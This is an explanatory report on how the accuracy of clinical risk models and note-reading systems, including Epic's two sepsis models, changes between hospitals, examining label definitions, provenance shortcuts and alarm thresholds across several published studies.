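The researchers also trained models on both physiological and timing inputs, then ignored the timing inputs when making predictions at the other hospital. Models trained in Boston usually performed better in Memphis this way than when they were trained without timing inputs. With only physiological inputs, the Boston model had learned a bizarre relationship between average blood pressure and risk. When timing inputs were included in training to account for the hospital's habits, the model associated low pressure with higher risk, as a physician would expect. The researchers thought of this test only after seeing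 their first results, and it was less clearly successful for models trained in Memphis. The Boston records were also from 2008 to 2012 and the Memphis records from 2016 to 2018, so some of the difference between the hospitals may be due to the different periods.

A model can also depend on clinicians' suspicions in a way that makes it look useful even at a single hospital. Epic's first sepsis model estimated every 20 minutes how likely an inpatient was to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined its predictions for 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took the highest score from each whole stay, then the highest score from before certain events.

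| Predictions included | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before any sign that clinicians were testing for or treating sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The signs in the last row were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture, which checks for bacteria in the blood. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria. Removing only the predictions made after the patient met the criteria therefore leaves in many that were made after a physician had begun to act. When these later predictions were removed too, 5% of the model's alarms were correct. Since 4.9% of all hospitalisations involved sepsis, an alarm carried almost no information. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers,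 suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

Part of the fall may have other causes. Patients' charts contained significantly fewer orders at the earlier cut-off, so the model had less information. The method may also disadvantage patients with sepsis, who may have only the first few hours to reach a high score, while a patient who neither has sepsis nor is treated for it has the whole stay. This could explain why the AUROC fell slightly below 0.5. But the AUROC had already fallen to 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues excluded only predictions made after the order for a blood culture, which suggests that clinicians' orders explain much of the fall.

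Version 2 of the model, which each hospital trains on its own records, has a much smaller drop in score in this test. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, version 2's AUROC fell by 0.03 or less at each of four sites. However, Epic reported that as of May 2025, 125 organisations were still using version 1 and 78 were using version 2.

### Labels built from local habits

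So far the labelling rule has been the same everywhere, but in practice a hospital often uses whichever rule is convenient for its data. In the Toronto and Stanford comparison, on average only about 20% of admissions with an abnormal blood result had the matching code. If the codes were the labels, a program that found every abnormal result and nothing else would have a PPV of about 20%. The same program would have a higher PPV at a hospital with more thorough coders.

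The training labels for Epic's first sepsis model depended on how hospitals kept records. Karandeep Singh, who led an evaluation of the model at Michigan, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that its developers identified cases from billing, although "people bill differently across services and hospitals". They also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. A model trained this way learns to predict which cases clinicians will recognise and when, and patients whose sepsis they overlook are labelled healthy. Epic and the Michigan group used different definitions of sepsis, so each result could be right under its own definition, and Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

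The best measurement of how much a definition matters comes from *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). They ran version 2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham for almost six months in 2024, without showing clinicians the scores. They then evaluated the same predictions for 198,494 encounters against three definitions of sepsis that a computer can apply to the record. The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) is used for public health surveillance, SEP-1 is used for American hospital quality reporting, and Sepsis-3 is the one researchers use most.

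| | ASE | SEP-1 | Sepsis-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the time of onset | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | Two signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | Culture or antibiotics |
| Encounters with sepsis | 3,881 (2.0%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 5,832 (2.9%) |
| Cases among 135,163 emergency patients sent home | 6 | 44 | 374 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| AUPRC | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
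| AUPRC divided by incidence | about 6 | about 13 | about 8 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the model's average PPV as one lowers the alarm threshold to catch more cases. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the incidence.

The model has its highest AUROC on SEP-1 but its highest AUPRC on Sepsis-3, mainly because AUPRC is based on precision (PPV), which, unlike AUROC, depends on how common the condition is. A model that catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else has a PPV of 19% if 2.9% of patients have sepsis, but only 9% if 1.2% have it. Dividing each AUPRC by the incidence, as in the last row, ranks the definitions in the same order as AUROC. Dutta and colleagues describe performance as highest for Sepsis-3, which is true of precision and calibration but not of AUROC. Precision is probably more useful than AUROC to a nurse who has to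 answer the alarms, because it measures what share of them are real.

The patients, records and model were the same, so the differences come from the definitions. Two hospitals could therefore report AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.94 for the model even if there were no real difference between them. The definitions also identify different patients. ASE requires sustained antibiotic treatment, so patients who go home from the emergency department can rarely qualify, while Sepsis-3 includes 374 of them.

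Although the model had trained on Sepsis-3, its AUROC was highest for SEP-1. Incorporation bias may be part of the reason, because SEP-1 relies on signs of inflammation such as a fast pulse or a fever, and the model's inputs include vital signs.

A definition of sepsis determines who counts as ill and when the illness began, and therefore which predictions count as early enough. Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's test and found no loss of AUROC under Sepsis-3 or ASE when they removed predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics. But Sepsis-3 dates onset from the first culture or antibiotic, so the main analysis had already left out nearly all of those predictions, and much the same probably applies to ASE. SEP-1 gives a fairer test because its time of onset doesn't depend on those orders, and there the AUROC fell slightly. Removing predictions made after the first lactate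 order, which doesn't determine onset under Sepsis-3, lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that this restriction also left a group in which sepsis was more common. Version 2 seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions than version 1 did, but the results under Sepsis-3 and ASE are weak evidence for this.

None of these times necessarily matches the moment when a physician would want a warning. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read vignettes of eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics, on average 7.0 hours before the onset of sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition. A model could sound an alarm five hours before the labelled onset and earn full credit, yet be two hours later than the clinicians' average time for starting treatment. The gap could be smaller in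 practice, because reading a vignette is easier than working a shift and clinicians who know a survey is about sepsis may treat sooner than usual.

### Clues to the hospital itself

Researchers often combine notes from several hospitals so that a model learns more than one style. This can backfire if the condition is more common in one hospital's notes than in another's. The model can learn to recognise the hospital from abbreviations or headings that have nothing to do with the illness, and raise or lower its estimate accordingly.

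Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, formally defined this problem and tested it on 4,405 social history sections, the part of a note that covers things like smoking and housing. Of these, 2,528 came from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington and 1,877 from intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database. Drug abuse appeared in 41.1% of the Washington notes and 19.8% of the Boston ones. The difference probably reflects how the notes were selected rather than how many patients in Seattle and Boston used drugs. The people who assembled the collection deliberately picked many notes with risk factors for training, and they sampled the two sources differently.

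Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, split the shortcut into two steps. With h for the hospital, the part of a prediction that rests on irrelevant clues is

P(condition | clues) = sum over h of P(condition | h) × P(h | clues)

In an invented example, an abbreviation makes it 95% likely that a note comes from Washington. The estimate from the abbreviation alone is 0.411 × 0.95 + 0.198 × 0.05, or about 40%. For a note whose style makes Boston 95% likely, the estimate is about 21%. The first estimate is nearly double the second before the model considers any mention of drugs. If Washington later screens all its patients and the true share there drops to 10%, the abbreviation still points to Washington and the model still starts from about 40%.

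Ordinary internal testing won't expose this. If researchers set aside a random fifth of the combined notes for testing, drug abuse is still about twice as common in the Washington notes as in the Boston notes, so the shortcut still raises the model's score. Ding and colleagues therefore drew test sets in which the link between source and drug abuse was weaker, absent or reversed, while keeping the overall share of positive notes and the mix of hospitals the same as in training. The AUPRC of a simple model that used only which words were present ranged from 0.87 to 0.95, falling as drug abuse became more common in the Boston notes.

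To correct for the source, the researchers gave the model the hospital as an extra input in training. To make a prediction, they ran the model on the note as if it had come from each hospital in turn, then averaged the results, weighted by each hospital's share of the training data. This narrowed the range of scores to between 0.90 and 0.94. The correction lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.02 when the original link became stronger instead of weaker, because the shortcut then helps.

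Deeper models do worse. Tan and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on data in which a condition was about four times as common in one source as in the other, then tested it on data with the ratio reversed. They report results for the group with the lowest accuracy, where a group is a combination of source and correct answer, such as Boston notes that mention drug abuse. That accuracy was 0.83 on the social history notes and 0.37 on a second task, predicting death in hospital from notes. The two sources in the second task were patients admitted through the emergency room and patients admitted by other routes, so a model can learn this kind of shortcut within a single hospital.

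The simplest remedy helped most. Tan and colleagues discarded training notes until the condition was equally common in both sources, which raised the two figures to 0.87 and 0.47. Most of the more elaborate methods they compared did little better than ordinary training, and the averaging method of Ding and colleagues did much worse when Tan's team used it with BERT, at 0.52 on the social history notes. A model's accuracy on data like its training data did not reliably predict its accuracy after the reversal. The size of the change in the link between source and condition predicted it much better.

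Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Interact*, looked for a correction for language models that needs less computation. They left the model unchanged and trained a short block of numbers placed before each note, then trained a second block to recognise the note's source and used it to cancel the source's influence. With GPT-2, AUPRC on the social history notes after a reversal was 0.92 when the training imbalance ran in one direction but only 0.65 when it ran in the other. A hospital that tests a correction in only one direction could easily overestimate how well it works.

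BERT and GPT-2 are small, old models, and the researchers in all three studies trained on labelled notes from both sources. A hospital that gives a current language model written instructions, without training it on labelled notes, doesn't teach it this shortcut. The shortcut is a greater risk for models that a vendor has trained on several hospitals' records. A hospital can ask the vendor how common the condition was in each hospital's share of the training data, and can check whether the model's errors change when the condition is more or less common in the test set than in the hospital's own records.

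## How far do scores move when text-reading systems change hospitals?

In 2017 the Mayo asthma program had an F1 of 0.937 on children's records at Mayo and 0.813 when researchers first ran it at Sanford Children's Hospital. After they adjusted it to Sanford's notes, its F1 there rose to 0.908, recovering about three quarters of the loss.

The two hospitals' notes differed more in wording than in content, but the researchers still needed local charts with known answers to adapt the program. *Natural Language Processing for Asthma Ascertainment in Different Practice Settings* (2018) describes a manual review of 595 Sanford children's charts to decide which children met the asthma criteria. The researchers used 298 of these children to adapt the program and kept the other 297 for a blind test. In that test, the program flagged 74 children and the chart review identified 72, with 66 on both lists,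 which gives an F1 of 0.90. The improvement therefore extended to charts that had not been used to adapt the program.

### Two sets of rules, exchanged

The move may not explain all of the first drop, from 0.937 to 0.813. Sanford's notes could be harder to read, in which case a program written at Sanford would also have scored below 0.937. Checking this requires comparing the imported program with a local one.

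*The effects of natural language processing on cross-institutional portability* (Ferraro, Ye and colleagues, 2017) compared two sets of rules written for the same software, one by a team at Intermountain Healthcare in Utah and the other by a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. The rules were meant to find 70 signs of influenza, such as fever or a runny nose, in emergency department notes. The teams worked independently, each using 200 notes from its own hospitals. The researchers then ran both sets of rules on 200 new notes from each place.

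| F1 | Utah notes | Pittsburgh notes |
|---|---|---|
| Utah rules | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Pittsburgh rules | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The Pittsburgh rules scored 0.03 lower in Utah than at home, but they did as well in Utah as the local team's own rules, so it would be wrong to blame the move for the drop. The Utah rules scored 0.09 lower in Pittsburgh than at home and 0.12 lower than Pittsburgh's own rules. Comparing only the Utah rules' scores at the two sites would have understated how much worse they did in Pittsburgh than the local rules.

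Most of that loss came from section headings. The Utah team wrote its rules to recognise about 150 variants of heading and use them as context. Pittsburgh's notes had 15 types of heading, none close enough to Utah's for the program to recognise, so it ignored large parts of the text. The program's sensitivity was 0.53, compared with 0.73 for the local rules, while PPV was 0.80 for both. The Pittsburgh rules read the whole note and often searched for a bare term without the words around it. The wording differed significantly between the two places for 49 of the 70 signs, but only Utah's rules, which were more specific, performed worse.

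The loss also affected the detection of influenza outbreaks, which was the purpose of the exercise. When Ferraro's team fed the extracted signs into a model that estimates the probability of influenza, its AUROC on Pittsburgh patients was 0.95 with the local rules and 0.84 with the Utah rules. On Utah patients, it was 0.93 with the local rules and 0.94 with the Pittsburgh rules.

### Five Scottish health boards

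*GS-BrainText* (Alex, Grover and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent test from Scotland, where regional health boards run the hospitals. The researchers collected 8,511 brain scan reports from five boards, and annotators labelled 2,431 of them for 24 findings, including tumours, atrophy (shrinkage of the brain) and several types of stroke. On the labelled reports, a rule-based program called EdIE-R had an overall F1 of 88.82 out of 100, ranging from 86.13 to 98.13 between boards.

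The published percentages and numbers of findings are enough to work out how many errors the program made at each board.

| Board | Reports | Findings present | False finds | Misses | PPV | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fife | 108 | 107 | 2 | 2 | 98.13 | 98.13 | 98.13 |
| Lothian | 143 | 121 | 7 | 2 | 94.44 | 98.35 | 96.36 |
| Grampian | 521 | 504 | 68 | 44 | 87.12 | 91.27 | 89.15 |
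| Greater Glasgow and Clyde | 1,009 | 808 | 162 | 61 | 82.18 | 92.45 | 87.01 |
| Tayside | 650 | 190 | 44 | 13 | 80.09 | 93.16 | 86.13 |

The program did best on reports from Fife, though its developers used none of them to write or refine its rules. They wrote the rules on reports from Lothian, where the program did well, and refined them on reports from Tayside, where it had its lowest F1. Familiarity with a board's reports therefore doesn't explain the order of the scores.

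Tayside's low F1 partly reflects how few findings its reports contain. It had 29 findings per 100 reports, while the other boards had between 80 and 99. F1 ignores correct negatives, so a board with few findings can have a low F1 even if the program makes few mistakes. The program made about 9 errors per 100 reports in Tayside, compared with 4 in Fife, 6 in Lothian, 21 in Grampian and 22 in Glasgow. Tayside is therefore the program's worst board by F1 but its third best by errors per report. If Tayside had as many findings per report as Grampian, with the same sensitivity and the same number of false finds, its F1 would be about 93. That estimate is somewhat high, because the program sometimes mistakes one type of stroke for another, so more strokes would mean more false finds.

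The results for Glasgow and Grampian are harder to explain. Their reports contained about as many findings each as those from Fife and Lothian, and their share of difficult findings was not unusual. Atrophy and small vessel disease (damage to the brain's smallest arteries), the two most common and easiest findings, made up between 52% and 58% of the total at every board. Alex and colleagues attribute the variation to local reporting conventions, which is plausible.

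The labels may also have contributed. At Fife and Lothian, the two boards with the highest scores, at least two annotators read every report. At the other three boards, a second annotator read only about 10% of the reports. The rest relied on a single annotator, whose mistakes can cause the program's correct answers to be marked wrong.

All five scores are probably too high, because the annotators corrected EdIE-R's output instead of starting from a blank report. If the program missed a small bleed and the annotator didn't notice, the final label wrongly records no bleed and the program is marked correct. Alex and colleagues acknowledge this risk and accepted it to save time. In Fife, pairs of annotators agreed with each other at an F1 of 84 to 91, while the program agreed with the final labels at 98. The gap may be partly because the agreement figures leave out the consultant neurologist,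 the most experienced annotator, but it probably also reflects the program's influence on the labels.

Small numbers also affect the ranking, since four more missed findings would have put Fife below Lothian. But the gap between those two boards and Glasgow is far too large to be due to chance.

F1 scores varied more between findings than between boards. They ranged from 22.22 to 100 across findings, but both extremes are based on only a few patients. The lowest score was for bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm, where the program found one of seven cases and raised one false alarm. The perfect scores were for two kinds of microbleed, with two and seven cases. Among findings with at least 30 cases, F1 ranged from 60.00 for ischaemic strokes (caused by a blocked artery) whose age and location weren't specified in the report, to 95.69 for atrophy. That range is still about three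 times as wide as the range between boards. A hospital in any of the five boards could expect good results for atrophy but couldn't assume the same for metastases (F1 76.19).

F1 also varied with patients' age, from 77.60 for those under 50 to 91.70 for those over 70. Radiologists don't expect strokes in younger patients, so they hedge more when they see a possible one, and a phrase such as "may possibly be an ischaemic infarct" is hard for both programs and annotators. Younger patients probably also have fewer findings, which lowers F1 as it did in Tayside. But sensitivity was also lower for younger patients, at 87% against 94%, so the number of findings doesn't fully explain the difference.

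### Language models on another hospital's notes

Rule-based programs fail on wording that nobody anticipated. Language models are trained on many ways of saying the same thing, so one would expect them to perform better than rules at a new hospital. Xie, Terman and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts*, tested models related to BERT that they had trained on 700 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Pennsylvania. The models classified each patient as seizure-free, still having seizures, or impossible to classify, and copied out the text that gave the frequency of seizures or the date of the last one.

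On 100 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Michigan, the share of patients classified correctly fell by 0.12. Scores on the copying tasks barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.89 for seizure frequency and from 0.88 to 0.87 for the last seizure. A model can copy out "3 seizures in the last 6 months" just by finding the phrase, but to decide whether the patient is free of seizures, it has to combine that phrase with the date of the last visit and other details in the note. In the Pennsylvania notes, copying errors were most closely associated with an unfamiliar key sentence, and classification errors with unfamiliar text around it.

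The copying results make the models look slightly better than they are. Only a third of the Michigan notes gave a seizure frequency, so much of a model's 0.89 could come from correctly returning nothing. A Michigan neurologist also judged the models' answers directly instead of marking the notes beforehand, so he or she may have accepted answers that an independent reader would have worded differently.

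The models' scores fell more on notes from other departments at Pennsylvania than on notes from Michigan. Classification scores fell by 0.17 on notes by neurologists who don't specialise in epilepsy, and by a further 0.12 on notes by clinicians outside neurology. A cardiologist may mention a seizure in one line and write a page about the heart. A hospital that tested the models on this task using only its epilepsy clinic's notes would have learned little about their performance on its other records.

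Headings caused problems here, as they had in Utah and Pittsburgh. The models could read only about 1,500 characters, so the researchers' software first extracted the section on the patient's recent history. Some Michigan notes had no such section, so the researchers added a list of phrases to search for and used the start of the note if none appeared. Even then, 15% of the extracts lacked some information the models needed. Current models can read a whole note at once, which removes this problem.

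A newer model's score fell less, despite a harder change of hospital. In *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, the Bern sleep-centre model's macro-F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.88 on Boston discharge summaries, even though the language changed from German to English and the researchers made no adjustments.

The source of the labels also changed. In Bern, two physicians read each record and a third settled disagreements. In Boston, the labels came from billing codes. A patient can have a code for high cholesterol even though the discharge summary never mentions it, and the model is then marked as missing a condition that wasn't in the text. The loss was mainly in sensitivity, as one would expect from such labels, but also from unfamiliar American phrasing. Some of the 0.04 drop may therefore reflect the labels rather than the model.

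In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models on reports from Leeds, Rotterdam and the Czech city of Brno, without training them on the task. For Leeds and Rotterdam, the models extracted the same nine facts about soft-tissue tumours, such as location and grade. The best average score was 0.76 on 300 English reports and 0.70 on 327 Dutch ones. Human readers also agreed with each other less on the Dutch reports (0.68) than on the English ones (0.73). The researchers conclude that the gap in scores probably reflects the reports and their labels more than any weakness of the models in Dutch. On 80 Czech reports, with a different list of facts, the best score was 0.76 and human agreement was 0.78.

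That conclusion holds for the average but not for every fact. Human agreement on tumour grade was almost the same at Leeds (0.73) and Rotterdam (0.72), but the best model scored 0.83 at Leeds and 0.61 at Rotterdam. Grade affects treatment, so a hospital that looked only at the average could miss a serious problem. Each average is also the best result from 90 combinations of model and prompting method, which the researchers selected using the same reports they used for scoring, and the best combination differed between Leeds and Rotterdam. A hospital that chose a combination in advance would probably get a slightly lower score.

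### Sister hospitals in Cleveland

A system can keep its accuracy when it moves to another hospital. In *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained a version of BERT to read surgeons' reports of heart operations and fill in a national registry. They trained it only on reports from the Cleveland Clinic's main campus. For common procedures, its F1 was 0.886 at the main campus, 0.887 at Hillcrest hospital and 0.924 at Fairview hospital, with no significant loss at the latter two.

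The three hospitals differed in their mix of operations and their surgeons. Bypass operations accounted for 35% of cases at the main campus and about 46% at the other two hospitals, which also repaired fewer valves. Some surgeons worked only at the smaller hospitals. Lee and colleagues regard the three sites' cultures and practices as fairly independent. A model that had only memorised phrases used by the main campus surgeons would presumably have done worse elsewhere.

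But the three hospitals had almost none of the differences that caused trouble in the other studies. They belong to one health system and keep their reports in one EHR. The model read only one kind of document, which surgeons write for much the same purpose everywhere, and the average report was about equally long at all three sites. The labels came from a registry with national definitions and outside audits. The researchers also built a simpler model that used only billing codes. Its F1 was about 0.61 at each hospital, which suggests that their coding was similar too. By contrast, the odds of a matching code for one condition differed 18-fold between Toronto and Stanford.

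The test also left out rare procedures because the smaller hospitals performed too few of them to give reliable scores. The model's F1 on these procedures was only 0.30, even at the main campus.

A change in the registry's definitions lowered the model's scores more than a change of hospital did. Lee and colleagues repeatedly trained the model on all but one version of the registry and tested it on the version they had left out. AUPRC was at least 0.96 for the four later versions and 0.63 for the earliest. The earliest version dates from before surgeons began replacing aortic valves through a catheter and before the registry separated two groups of procedures.

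The Cleveland result is therefore good evidence that a health system can train a model at its largest hospital and use it for common procedures at its other hospitals, if they all share software and definitions. It is weak evidence that the model would work at a hospital that buys it from outside.

### Have stronger models narrowed the gap?

| Test | System | Sites | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
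| Mayo asthma program, 2017 | Rules | Mayo to Sanford | Home against away, then local adjustment | F1 0.94 to 0.81, then 0.91 |
| Ferraro and colleagues, 2017 | Rules | Utah and Pittsburgh | Imported against local rules on the same notes | F1 0.12 lower in Pittsburgh, equal in Utah |
| Xie and colleagues, 2023 | BERT type, trained at home | Pennsylvania to Michigan | Home against away, with changed preprocessing | Classification down 0.12, copying down 0.01 |
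| Lee and colleagues, 2024 | BERT type, trained at home | Cleveland main campus to two sister hospitals | Home against away, with shared registry and EHR | F1 0.89 to 0.89 and 0.92 |
| Spaanderman and colleagues, 2025 | 15 language models, not trained on the task | Leeds and Rotterdam | Same task in two languages, with human agreement for comparison | Best score 0.76 and 0.70 |
| *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, 2026 | Language model, trained at home | Bern to Boston | Home against away, with new language and label source | Macro-F1 0.92 to 0.88 |
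| Alex and colleagues, 2026 | Rules | Five Scottish boards | One program, labels made by correcting its output | F1 0.86 to 0.98 |

Between unrelated hospitals, the older systems' scores fell by up to 0.12, while the 2026 model's fell by 0.04 even though the language also changed. This fits GPT-4's 2024 results on notes about inflammatory bowel disease from several institutions. A smaller drop is also to be expected because a model that can interpret "SOB" as short of breath and read a whole note without relying on headings avoids the faults that hurt the Utah rules. Stronger models have probably narrowed the gap, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The tasks, labels and hospitals differ from row to row, and none of these studies ran old and new systems on the same notes from the same pair of hospitals.

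*Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison of older and newer models. One task was to link related terms in a note, such as a drug and its dose. On notes from MIMIC-III, BERT-type models trained on a single source had an average F1 of 0.43, while small language models trained the same way averaged 0.65. A language model trained on two sources, without either sharing its notes, reached 0.86. The two averages each combine a model trained on MIMIC-III with one trained elsewhere, so they don't show how much scores fall when a model moves to another hospital. The results do suggest that adding a second training source helped about as much as replacing BERT with a newer model. In another comparison on MIMIC-III, however, the BERT-type models did slightly better than the newer ones, at 0.782 against 0.775.

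A model that understands a note perfectly can still lose points because it doesn't know the local annotators' habits. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o, without any training on the task, on a collection of sample medical reports. Its F1 was 0.60 when an answer had to exactly match the words the annotators marked, and 0.83 when an overlapping phrase of the right type was enough. If the annotators marked "chest pain" and the model returned "severe chest pain", it would fail by the strict standard and pass by the lenient one. A more capable model won't fix this unless someone gives it the local rules or a few examples.

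Model size seems to matter little above about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In tests by Spaanderman and colleagues, models below that size averaged 0.57, those with 4 to 40 billion parameters averaged 0.77, and those with more than 150 billion averaged 0.78. Models specialised for medicine averaged 0.73.

Tests of more recent models are weaker evidence of portability than their scale suggests. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had almost the same overall score on two outside datasets, 3.71 and 3.75. But its tasks simulate a medical consultation, and one of the datasets consists of patient summaries from published case reports, which are written far more carefully than a resident's daily notes.

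Zhong, Porto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction*, compared 22 language models on 2,416 real reports on stroke procedures at three Brown University Health hospitals. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, was right 94.8% of the time. That figure pools the three hospitals, which follow a common reporting standard. The researchers chose eight facts that all three document consistently and dropped others, such as the number of attempts to remove the clot, partly because their format varied. They then scored the other models only where the best model had found an answer and a reference label existed. These choices were sensible for comparing models, but they removed many of the cases in which differences between the hospitals' records would have caused errors.

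## How far do risk predictions move between hospitals?

Models that predict sepsis or death mainly use structured data, so unfamiliar headings and phrases affect them less than they affected the note-reading programs. But a risk model gives each patient a score, and the hospital must choose the score that triggers an alarm. At a new hospital, the model may rank patients less accurately, which lowers its AUROC, and the same score may correspond to a different risk.

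Much of the evidence concerns Epic's two sepsis models, because many hospitals use them. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

### Version 1

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model, based on three sites. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported 0.63 for 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model raised alarms in 18% of hospitalisations, and 12% of those alarms were correct. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Epic and the Michigan group defined sepsis and its onset differently, which explains part of the gap.

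Other hospitals had similar results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list version 1's AUROC at nine hospitals in one network. The values ran from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. The two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of admissions, had the two lowest AUROCs.

### Version 2 at four health systems

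Version 1 of Epic's model was a form of logistic regression. Version 2, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own records. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic set the structure and inputs of the model used at Mass General Brigham. Local staff then matched each input to the equivalent entry in their records and trained the model on about 250,000 emergency visits and hospital stays.

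The largest test of version 2, published in February 2026, covers 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had tuned the model on their own past patients. The researchers used the scores that the software produced in daily use, applied the Sepsis-3 definition at every site, and ignored scores produced after sepsis began. To compare alarms fairly, they found the score threshold at each site that would flag 60% of the patients with sepsis.

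| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One large academic | One large academic | Six, academic and community | One safety-net |
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
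| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

(A safety-net hospital is one that treats many patients who are poor or uninsured.)

Staff who answer the alarms would easily notice these differences. For every 1,000 encounters at each hospital, the alarm would flag about 190 at Michigan, 25 of them with sepsis, and a little over 50 at MetroHealth, about 11 of them with sepsis.

Among the sites, OHSU has only the third-best AUROC but the highest PPV, because sepsis is most common there. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as at OHSU, and the model's sensitivity and specificity at MetroHealth stayed the same, its PPV there would be about 50% instead of 20%.

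The table also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, since those scores are unstable. The researchers therefore excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan but only 10% at Emory. Counting the excluded patients as missed would reduce sensitivity from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Clinicians probably recognise many of these patients without a model, since the patients are already very ill on arrival. But the figures depend on how quickly each hospital draws and processes blood.

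The researchers attribute much of the spread in AUROC to differences between the hospitals' patients.

### One alarm threshold at four sites

Epic suggests a score of 25 as the alarm threshold for a first evaluation (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). Suppose all four health systems had adopted that threshold.

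At Michigan, 60% of the patients with sepsis reach a score of 14, but fewer reach 25, so an alarm set at 25 would miss more than 40% of cases. At the other three sites, 60% of the patients with sepsis reach 29 or higher, so the same alarm would catch more than 60%. It would also produce more false alarms there than the table implies and the 60% standard requires, though the published figures don't show how many more.

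The score isn't a probability, so 25 doesn't mean a 25% risk. Each site also trained its own version, so a 25 at Michigan and a 25 at Emory come from different models. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was only 9. It caught 82% of cases, with a positive predictive value of 11%.

A hospital can correct a badly placed threshold fairly easily if it has past scores and knows which patients had sepsis. Changing the threshold won't improve a low AUROC, because it doesn't change how the model ranks patients.

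### What local tuning can take credit for

The four health systems kept version 1 running in the background so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV ranged from 7% to 14% at 60% sensitivity. Version 2 was better at every site and threshold.

Version 2 is clearly the better model, but in relative terms its results vary between hospitals about as much as version 1's did. The chance that the model puts a pair of patients in the wrong order, which is 1 minus AUROC, was between 16% and 35% for version 1 and between 8% and 18% for version 2. This error rate roughly halved, but at the worst site it was still more than twice the rate at the best. With both versions, the highest PPV was also about twice the lowest. The range of AUROC narrowed from 0.19 to 0.10, but AUROC can't exceed 1, so ranges tend to shrink as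 models improve.

The study can't show whether local tuning, the most visible change, caused the improvement, because Epic changed several things at once and none of the four sites ran version 2 without tuning it. Version 2 has a different mathematical form. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input and was trained on billing-based labels, while version 2 was trained on Sepsis-3 labels, the definition also used in this test.

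The comparison may also favour version 2 slightly because clinicians saw its alarms but not version 1's. If an alarm prompts a physician to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and the alarm then counts as correct. This effect is probably small, because the rate of sepsis at each site stayed close to its historical level and clinicians had been receiving version 1's alarms beforehand.

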